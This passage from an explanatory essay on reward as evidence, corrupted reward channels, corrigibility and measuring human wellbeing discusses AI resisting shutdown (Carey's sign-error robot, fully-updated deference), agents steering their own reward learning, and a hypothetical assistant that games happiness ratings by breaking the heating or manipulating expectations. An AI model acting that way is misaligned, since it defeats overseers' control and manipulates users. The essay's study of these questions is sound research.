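A robot has less reason to consult a human who makes mistakes. If the desk's owner gave the wrong answer more than about 38% of the time, the robot would do better to clear the desk after one reading without asking. A car driving a toddler to preschool has even less reason to let its passenger switch it off. Making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants would strengthen its incentive to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this would also make the robot less useful.

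### The written reward function as a clue

Designers usually do write a reward function, and a robot can treat that as evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that the robot knows the function and the environment the designer had in mind. They also assume that designers tend to choose functions that produce good behaviour in that environment:

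$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\,]\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and $w^*$ is the set that matches what the designer wants. $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment, and $\phi(\xi)$ gives the features of the path $\xi$ that a robot following $\tilde{w}$ would take there. $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. The robot infers the likely values of $w^*$ from $\tilde{w}$.

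In their experiment, a robot has to reach a target on a map that is 5% lava, but its designer trained it on a map of only dirt and grass. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the weight the designer wrote gives no information about the one they wanted. Suppose the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would take a short cut through the lava. The robots in the experiment instead scored each step by the worst of the plausible weights, so they went around the lava.

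The method worked reliably when the robot had a direct indicator for each type of ground, and about as well when it had only raw sensor readings. It worked less well when the robot received only the output of a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The same caution that makes the robot avoid lava would also make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

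### When the reward channel is corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents that don't know how their evidence relates to the truth. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, but the agent observes

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

where $C_s$ is an unknown corruption function. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. They compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that uses it as evidence and maximises the expected true reward.

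If any reward function could be the true one and rewards could be corrupted in any way, neither agent can do well in all cases. The robot would observe the same numbers whether a high reading in the shower was false and a high reading for baking cakes correct, or the reverse. Everitt and colleagues prove that in this situation any agent's worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knew the true reward function, is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

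Everitt and colleagues conclude that treating reward as evidence is "no magic bullet". Even when they assume that at most a few states are corrupt, that high true rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there, both agents do almost as badly as possible in some cases. With 100 states that might be corrupt and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss approaches 0.99 per step. The agent that uses reward as evidence settles in whichever state its prior beliefs and the readings favour, and it may have no way to learn that the reading there is false.

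Cross-checking is a better remedy. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where the sensor short-circuits. If it could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower, the short circuit wouldn't affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward function when it can check each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. With one corrupt state, three checks are enough, because at least two of them will give the true reward.

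Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning passes this test only in some settings, because a person's actions mostly give information about nearby states. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a robot always misreads the human's action in a certain state, so it stays there forever, believing the human likes that state. A robot can learn about any situation from stories, wherever it is, and a supervisor can judge situations for it while it is safely back in the laboratory. People combine all these sources, learning values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories, and from their parents' judgements.

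When an agent can't cross-check its rewards, it can choose at random among states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of always choosing the highest. In one test, a grid of 25 squares included one corrupt square with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A standard learner spent nearly all its time on that square and averaged a true reward of about 0.01. The random method depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones. Agents using it averaged up to 0.77 when the grid had four good squares worth 0.9 each, but at most 0.38 when it had only one good square.

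### Evidentialism about natural minds

De Font-Reaulx applies the same idea to people and animals to answer the puzzle of how one thing could be both an inborn teaching signal and a person's ultimate goal. He proposes that inborn reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and obtain. In the formal model, a parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$. The agent doesn't observe $\theta$, but after each step it receives an observation $o$, which it can use to update its beliefs about $\theta$. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the observation is the basic value itself.

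He compares this to vision. Light on the retina lets the brain represent how far away a tree is, but the representation is about the tree, not the retina. Similarly, a sweet taste can change how much a person values a food without itself being what they value. A reward from an electrode then resembles an optical illusion, which people can discount when they know its source. Reflection can also change values without any new reward. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

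The brain doesn't need to do Bayesian calculations for this to work. It can use the ordinary temporal-difference rule, with the observation $o$ in place of the reward $r$. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, the estimates still converge to the correct values provided that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s, a, s', \theta^*\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s')$$

so the signal may be noisy but has to be right on average. (The proof also assumes a separate estimate for each state.) Suppose a bowl of lentils has a basic value of 1, and the signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The estimate approaches 1.

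De Font-Reaulx's example of failure is a mind whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar. If a doughnut has a basic value of −1 but its sweetness always produces a signal of 1, the mind's estimate of that value approaches 1 as it eats more doughnuts. Only another source of information, such as the label, can correct the estimate.

One objection is that this is no longer reinforcement learning. De Font-Reaulx replies that it is a more general version of reinforcement learning, with the standard model as a special case. Another objection is that basic value commits him to real values existing in the world. He denies this, because he defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that motivates a person in proportion to its size. He imagines a person called Kurt, who optimises for holiness, and argues that we can explain everything Kurt does even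 if nothing is holy.

This reply explains Kurt's behaviour, but it creates a problem for the claim about learning. If nothing is holy, no signal can be either right on average or misleading about holiness. Similarly, calling sweetness misleading requires some standard that makes healthy eating the true target. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything in the world supplies such a standard as a separate question.

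He also concludes that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because it would be deliberately misleading itself about its target. Addiction makes this conclusion less certain for people. Understanding that a reward signal is false doesn't always correct the values that drive behaviour, just as two lines in a drawing can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal.

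### Who chooses the prior

All these agents start with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence arrives, and a model of how the evidence arises. In the desk example, someone had to supply the 50%, the rate of stuck sensors, and the assumption that sensors break independently. Suppose instead that a fault has a 10% chance of affecting all the sensors together. The robot's confidence then can't exceed about 91%, however many high readings it gets. At that level clearing is worth 5.5 and asking 8.1, so the robot always asks. It has the same goal as the robot that stopped asking after three readings, and differs only in what its designers assumed about faults.

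An agent that treats reward as evidence therefore still needs someone to specify its prior and its model of human error. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the lava experiment, takes a prior over true reward functions as given. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits many combinations of desires and errors, so an agent can't learn the model of error just by watching people. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot that infers what an imperfect person wants can do better than one that follows orders literally, but its performance suffers if it is wrong about what the person cares about or how rational they are.

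Using a prior over possible answers still helps, because the designer only has to include the right answer, not know which one it is. Evidence can then correct a poor initial guess, unless the prior gives the right answer zero probability.

A programming mistake can have the same effect. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot with a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which and can tell the robot to stop. In one robot in ten, a sign error turns the −50 into 54. That robot prefers the risky action in both cases, so it takes it whatever the human says. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the other cases can gain. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the stop command allows an average of 0.9, but a faulty robot that can find a way around the command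 will still use it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related objection, about agents that have learned all they can, against Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paper clips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about which colour people want, so it has a reason to find that out but no reason to let anyone switch it off. An agent that expects to become this certain may also resist being switched off beforehand, so that it can act on what it learns.

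Defenders answer that an agent with a good prior would by then know what people want, so switching it off would be a mistake. That is correct, but as Carey points out, a shutdown button is for when everything else has failed, including the prior. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind shuts down on request under certain conditions, including that the human never makes the request unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

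Other researchers think uncertainty alone isn't enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximising a single stream of reward can't satisfy all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment where the agent can replace its own rewards. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with preferences that leave some options unranked and values that no amount of anything else can outweigh.

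An agent may also be able to choose its evidence. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, describes a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker would bring a reward of 10, and success as a doctor a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child maximises reward by asking the mother, even if asking her lowers the reward by 1. If both parents would say "doctor", the child maximises reward by not asking. The child then remains undecided, gives each career half weight, and pursues banking.

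This happens because the parent's answer determines the agent's goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, $\theta$ is fixed before the game starts, so the robot can learn about it but not change it. Armstrong and colleagues propose a similar fix, telling the agent to pursue the goal that people would have written down if they had never switched it on. The agent can still forge a note, but the forgery gives it no information about what people would have written. The designer must define in advance what counts as people writing down a goal. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the agent can almost certainly steer that process.

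## What a reward function for human wellbeing would have to measure

Suppose people had written down the goal "make people's lives go well" before switching the agent on. To turn that goal into a reward function, somebody would have to decide what makes a life go well, find a way to measure it, and choose a rule for combining the results when an action helps one person and hurts another.

Wellbeing, as philosophers use the word, is what is ultimately good for a person. Money isn't part of it, because money is good only for what it brings. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) divides theories of wellbeing into the usual three families, which identify it with pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of goods.

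### Pleasure, desires and lists

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. A reward function based on this view would need to measure only how strong each pleasure or pain is and how long it lasts. It would therefore give a life in the experience machine the same score as a real life that felt the same, which many philosophers think is a mistake.

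The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes another awkward case, in which a soul in heaven chooses between eighty years as a human being and a life of any length as an oyster that feels faint pleasure. If the human life is worth 100 units a year and the oyster's is worth 0.01, the oyster's life is worth more in total once it exceeds 800,000 years. Many people would still choose the human life. John Stuart Mill held that pleasures also differ in quality, so that no amount of the oyster's pleasure could match the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. A designer who agreed with Mill would have to rank kinds of pleasure as well as measure their amounts.

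Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. The reward function would have to measure both the person's desires and the state of the world, because someone who only dreams of having written a novel hasn't got what they wanted. Derek Parfit's counterexample is an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. The addict wakes every morning with a strong desire for the drug and can always satisfy it, because the drug is free and always available. A function that gave a point for each satisfied desire would award 365 points a year for getting someone addicted, much as Anna's assistant did well by getting her hooked on daily targets.

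A desire theorist can give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. But an orphan who has grown up in a monastery might choose to stay because he has no idea what it would be like to work outside as a cook or a gardener. He gets the life he wants, though he might have had a better one. Some desire theorists therefore ask what he would want if he knew all the facts. The agent would have to guess the answer, because no sensor can record it.

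Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A reward function based on such a theory would have to measure each item and assign it a weight. It would give a high score to someone with great knowledge and many friends, even if that person neither enjoyed nor wanted either. A hybrid theory avoids this by counting an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

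A designer can use the theories to test a proposed measure even if nobody settles which theory is right. Butlin does this with inborn human reward, asking whether a life full of it would be a good life. Such a life would probably include plenty of food, good company and little pain. Of the items on a list of goods, it seems most likely to lack knowledge and achievement, unless progress in learning is itself an inborn reward.

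### When moments add up

Pleasure is the candidate most like a reward signal, because it comes in moments that one could score and add up. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that continually recorded the height of a person's pleasure as a curve. The area under the curve between two times would be the quantity of happiness in that period.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, work out when this is legitimate. They call the pleasure or pain of a single moment instant utility and the value of a whole episode total utility. They propose these conditions:

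| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Neutral time | Adding a period that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant doesn't change the total. |
| Better moments | Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total. |
| Better parts | Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. |

The conditions hold exactly when some function $v$ ranks episodes correctly by

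$$\int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

where $u(t)$ is the instant utility at time $t$ and $T$ is the length of the episode. The function $v$ converts a reported score into an amount that one can add. It never decreases, and it converts 0 to 0.

How a designer converts pain ratings into amounts of pain can change which of two treatments counts as worse. Suppose patients rate the pain of one treatment 2 for ten minutes and the pain of another 8 for three minutes. Multiplying each rating by its duration gives 20 and 24, so the second treatment is worse. But if a pain rated 8 is only three times as bad as one rated 2, the totals are 20 and 18, and the first treatment is worse. A designer who adds raw scores is assuming that equal steps on the scale are equal differences in pleasure or pain.

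Under these conditions, the order of the moments doesn't matter and later moments count as much as earlier ones, as in a return with a discount factor of 1. This seems to conflict with the view that a life that improves is better than one that gets worse. Part of the conflict disappears if instant utility already includes the effects of what came before. How pleasant a long afternoon walk is depends on whether the walker played tennis all morning, and success may feel better after years of failure. But someone who thinks the improving life is better even when it feels no better has to reject the condition about better parts.

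The scale also needs a true zero, which Kahneman and colleagues compare to the neutral point for temperature. If a person puts one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold, and this neutral feeling is the same in both despite the difference in water temperature. If an agent's sensor read +1 when a person felt nothing in particular, the agent could increase its return by prolonging situations that leave people feeling neutral, such as sitting in a waiting room.

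These rules apply once somebody has decided that experience is the right standard, for example when comparing two ways of doing a painful medical procedure. They don't show that pleasure is all that matters, as Kahneman and colleagues say themselves.

### The moment and the memory

Few people will report their feelings every minute, so most measures of experience depend on asking afterwards. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested how well memory represents the original experience. They asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice, once with each hand. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds, while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students had the long trial first. During both trials,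 the students used a dial to rate their discomfort from moment to moment, from 0 to 14.

The students then chose which trial to repeat. Of the 32, 22 chose the long trial, although it contained all the discomfort of the short one and more. Of the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 did. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

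The pattern makes sense if people judge an episode by averaging its worst moment and its last. The 21 students reported an average discomfort of 8.5 after 60 seconds of the long trial and 4.4 after 90. If we treat their discomfort as steady for the first minute and as falling evenly after that, the two trials compare as follows:

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort (points × seconds) | 510 | about 704 |
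| Average of worst and last moments | 8.5 | 6.45 |

Just over half of all the students correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer. Yet on average they remembered it as less uncomfortable. One muttered that "the choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

*Back to Bentham?* describes the same effect in a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before, and these patients later judged the whole procedure less unpleasant. In an earlier study, the length of the procedure had almost no connection with how bad patients later said it was.

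If an agent's reward depended on how an experience is remembered, it would get more reward for adding the pointless minute and almost none for making the procedure shorter. Kahneman and colleagues consider the students' choice a mistake and doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after the first minute. But they also see a dilemma for doctors, because patients who only hear about the extra minute would probably refuse it, while patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one. Broome's *More pain or less?* (1996) discusses the same moral problem.

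There is a good case for tracking moments, because remembering and dreading also happen in moments. Suppose the extra minute adds 2 points of discomfort but spares the patient 1 point of dread on each of five evenings before their next appointment. The patient is then 3 points better off overall, and the benefit is larger if they attend an appointment they would otherwise have missed. An agent that tracks moments can count all of this if it follows the patient for long enough, whereas one that tracks only memory has no reason to count discomfort the patient has forgotten.

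Constantly asking people how they feel would be a burden, but an agent could reduce that burden. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. An agent with a clock could measure the duration and would need to ask only about the average feeling.

Watching what people choose wouldn't solve the problem. *Back to Bentham?* describes a hypothetical patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock every time, so he uses both equally often. Ordinary people also mispredict how they will feel. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) attributes these mistakes partly to underestimating how well people adapt to change and partly to exaggerating the importance of whatever one is thinking about.

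### Happiness and surprise

Even a perfect record of how happy a person is at each moment might not show how much reward they are getting. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to make 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were. On average, they started with £20 and finished with £28.51. Their average happiness went from 60 to 54 on a scale of 0 to 100, a change small enough to be due to chance.

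The equation that best explained the ratings was

$$\text{Happiness}_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j$$

Here $CR_j$ is the certain reward, if the person took it on trial $j$. If they gambled instead, $EV_j$ is the gamble's average payoff and $RPE_j$ is the prediction error, the result minus that average. The weights $w$ differ from person to person. In this equation $\gamma$ is a forgetting factor applied to past trials, unlike the discount factor, which applies to future rewards. Its average was 0.61, so £1 received five trials ago had $0.61^5 \approx 8\%$ of the effect of £1 received now.

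Suppose, with invented weights, that happiness rises by 3 points for each pound of expectation and by 6 for each pound of prediction error:

| Gamble | Expected | Result | Prediction error | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win £2 or nothing | £1 | £2 | £1 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Win £2 or nothing | £1 | £0 | −£1 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| Lose £2 or nothing | −£1 | £0 | £1 | −3 + 6 = 3 |

Getting nothing makes a person less happy in the second row and happier in the third, although the money is the same.

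The equation accounted for an average of 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. The researchers found the same pattern in two more laboratory experiments, with 22 and 21 people, one of which kept the participants' current earnings on the screen. They then put the task in a smartphone game. Its 18,420 unpaid players made over 200,000 ratings, and again their earnings rose on average while their happiness didn't. FORRT's replication atlas lists Vanhasbroeck and colleagues' 2021 repeat of the study as successful.

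In temporal-difference learning, the mouse's cheese still brings a reward of 1 after the prediction error has shrunk to zero. People's happiness in these experiments behaved more like the error than the reward. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the size of a reward from its probability. They found that happiness depended on surprises that helped people learn the probabilities, rather than on the size of the reward.

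The experiments show that a designer can't assume a happier person has just received more reward. But they involved small prizes and lasted minutes, so they don't show that a good marriage stops making people happy once they expect it to be good. Satisfaction with one's life as a whole may work differently.

### Why dissatisfaction might be useful

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, ask why evolution would produce creatures that get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. They gave simulated agents the reward

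$$f = w_1 r + w_2\,[\,r - Q(s,a)\,] + w_3\,[\,r - \rho\,]$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward from the task and $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of its action. The second term produces habituation, since the same food brings less reward once the agent expects it. The third compares the reward with an aspiration level $\rho$. As in the optimal reward problem, the researchers searched for the weights and the aspiration level that led agents to collect the most ordinary reward.

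The agents looked for food on a seven-by-seven grid, where each step on the food square brought an ordinary reward of 1. The table shows the average total over a lifetime for the best agent of each kind.

| World | Ordinary reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands somewhere random after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
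| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it drives exploration. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square brings a reward of −0.95. The agent soon values that square below zero and moves to one it hasn't tried, whose value is still zero. An agent with only the ordinary reward gets 0 on every empty square and wanders at random until it finds the food.

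Habituation and comparison both help when the food moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent with only the ordinary reward can come to value the food square at 100, so it keeps waiting there long after the food has gone. If the agent also habituates and compares, it values the square at about 1 and gives up sooner.

Dubey and colleagues then treat the adjusted reward $f$ as the agent's happiness. By this measure, the agents that collected the most food tended to be moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be content on any empty square and would probably never find the food. In another task, agents chose among ten options whose payoffs kept changing. Raising the aspiration level a little at every step worked best, earning 34,609 on average against 32,220 for ordinary reward, but the agent's happiness kept falling. When all ten options were about equally good,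 comparison made agents less happy without improving their results.

The simulations don't justify calling the agents "unhappy". Subtracting 0.95 from every reward doesn't make anything feel worse, and in a task that never ends it doesn't even change which policy is best. The subtraction matters in these simulations because the agents' estimates start at zero. To call a negative number unhappiness, we need a true neutral point, and the simulations don't provide one. Dubey and colleagues admit that their definition is simple and blurs the distinction between wanting and liking. Their results still offer a plausible reason why satisfaction doesn't last, which is that a creature that stayed satisfied would stop looking for something better.

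### An agent paid by reported happiness

Suppose an assistant gets its reward from a user's happiness ratings. It finds the user a warmer, drier flat, and the ratings go up. After a few months the user is used to the flat and the ratings fall back, even though the flat is still warm and dry. The assistant could then get more reward by letting the heating fail and repairing it just before the next rating.

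It could also manage the user's expectations. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that has to announce a one-hour delay. If each hour of delay counts like a loss of £1 in the invented example, an unexpected one-hour delay lowers a passenger's happiness by 6. If the airline first announces a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, passengers expect to lose three hours on average, so a one-hour delay is two hours better than expected. The lowered expectation changes their happiness by −9 and the better-than-expected outcome by +12, for a total of +3. The passengers are happier than if the flight had left on time as they expected, even though they still lose an hour.

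The signals of distress and happiness that Silver proposed as a safeguard would have this weakness. OpenAI had a similar problem when GPT-4o learned to please its users.

An assistant might also persuade people to want less. This can be good advice. Dubey and colleagues mention gratitude and mindfulness exercises, and someone with an incurable illness may be much better off for adjusting their hopes. But the same advice would keep another person in a bad job they could leave. Both would report feeling better, so the ratings alone wouldn't show which of them the assistant had helped.

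Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole avoids some of these tricks, because the answer depends less on the last few minutes. But the Happier Lives Institute argues in a working paper that equating wellbeing with life satisfaction amounts to a desire theory that gives priority to desires about one's whole life. If so, the life satisfaction view has trouble with the same cases, such as the orphan in the monastery, who might report complete satisfaction.

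A designer could add facts that don't depend on the user's mood, such as whether the flat is dry and whether the user has friends. That would make the reward harder to manipulate, but the designer would then be using an objective list and have to choose its items and their weights.

### Whose wellbeing counts

In March 2022, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said on the company's podcast that a general AI would need some kind of value system. If its top-level goal were to keep humans happy, he asked, "which set of humans, what does happiness mean"? He said AI developers would need help from philosophers, psychologists and sociologists.

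Wellbeing is easiest to measure among the people who use the system, but the system also affects others. For example, an assistant that negotiates rents for tenants affects landlords who never rate it.

If a reward function covers several people, its designer needs to know whether a rating of 7 means the same thing from each of them. *Back to Bentham?* gives some evidence that people use similar scales. In one group of 53 colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated each patient's discomfort every minute. The observer's highest and last estimates predicted the patients' own later judgements, with a correlation of 0.71. This suggests that some comparison between people is possible, at least for physical pain, but it doesn't rule out that some people feel everything more strongly than they show.

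Inferring wellbeing from choices makes it harder to compare one person's with another's, because preferences don't fix the scale of a reward function. Doubling one person's reward function fits their choices equally well, but it gives them twice the weight when an agent adds it to someone else's.

Suppose the designer has solved this, and the agent can choose among three policies that affect Anna and her neighbour Ben. Under simple addition, the best policy has the highest total score. Under a priority rule, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. The agent could apply such a rule by adding the square roots of the scores. Under a stricter rule, only the worst-off person's score counts.

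| Policy | Anna | Ben | Total | Sum of square roots | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1 | **17** | 5.00 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 14 | **5.24** | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4.90 | **6** |

Each rule leads to a different policy. Addition lets a large gain for Anna outweigh Ben's misery. The strictest rule justifies any loss to Anna that gives Ben a tiny improvement, so long as she doesn't end up below him. The priority rule is a compromise, but its result depends on where the scale's zero is. If the designer adds 10 to every score, the sums of square roots become 8.42, 8.23 and 8.00, and policy A wins. Under addition, A wins on either scale.

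People's feelings about one another also affect total happiness. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that unequal results in a game made people less happy on average, both when they got less than their partner and when they got more. An agent that added up happiness would therefore have some reason to avoid inequality that people notice, but it could also raise the total by hiding the inequality from them.

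Future people create a further problem, because an agent's actions may determine how many people there will be. Suppose the agent can bring about a world of 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 80 each, or a world of a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. The totals are 800 billion and 1 trillion, so adding up wellbeing ranks the second world higher, even though its people have lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The example of the oyster's long life raises the same problem within a single life.

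Maximising the average avoids that result, but it counts against creating a person with a wellbeing of 70 in a world where everyone else has 80, even if that person would be delighted to be alive. If the agent counted only the people who will exist whatever it does, it would have no reason to avoid creating people whose lives would be full of suffering. Even simple addition depends on where the zero point is set. If a life is worth living only above 2 on this scale, each of the trillion lives is worse than no life.

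An ordinary discount factor would largely decide how much future people count, even if nobody had discussed the question. With a factor of 0.99 per year, a person living 500 years from now has a weight of about 0.0066, so one person today counts as much as about 152 people then. A small discount may be reasonable if it represents the chance that those people will never exist, but it is hard to defend as a judgement that their pain matters less.

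### Scoring AI systems on flourishing

Some researchers have begun to turn such choices into tests. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions for language models. More than three quarters of them, including questions on anatomy, philosophy and personal finance, have a fixed correct answer. The rest ask for advice in ordinary situations, and other language models judge that advice while acting as experts, such as a financial professional.

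The benchmark scores models in seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. A model's overall score is the geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root, so one very low score pulls down the result. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models tested, with 72 out of 100. The researchers set a target of 90, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

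Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, chose the first five areas in 2017 because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. He added financial stability as a way to keep the others secure. Faith was added by Gloo, the technology company that directed the research, and the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Barna had found that people with an active church community tend to flourish more in other areas of life. VanderWeele regarded religious community as a path to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues reply that, for many religious people, communion with God is central to what flourishing means.

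The choice of what to include affects the results. o3 scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on everything else. Without faith, its overall score would have been 78. Either overall score, with or without faith, would look like a measurement of how good o3 is for people, but the two differ only because one includes faith.

The benchmark also measures a model's answers rather than their effect on people's lives, so a model can gain points for health by knowing anatomy, whether or not anybody who consults it gets healthier. This is prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense, because the judges score advice that nobody has followed. One of the judges, GPT-4o mini, comes from the same company as the winning model, and the researchers plan to check for favouritism. They say the benchmark doesn't examine wider economic effects, such as lost jobs, or how well its list applies in different cultures.

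Interest in the subject has since spread to the large AI developers. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, has co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities.

A test can be useful for comparing models and still be a bad reward. The Flourishing AI Benchmark gives its lowest score both to harmful advice and to answers that are useless because the model defers to someone else or doesn't respond to the question. If a developer used that rule as a reward, a model that was uncertain about a user's chest pain could score no lower for a harmful guess than for referring the user to a doctor.
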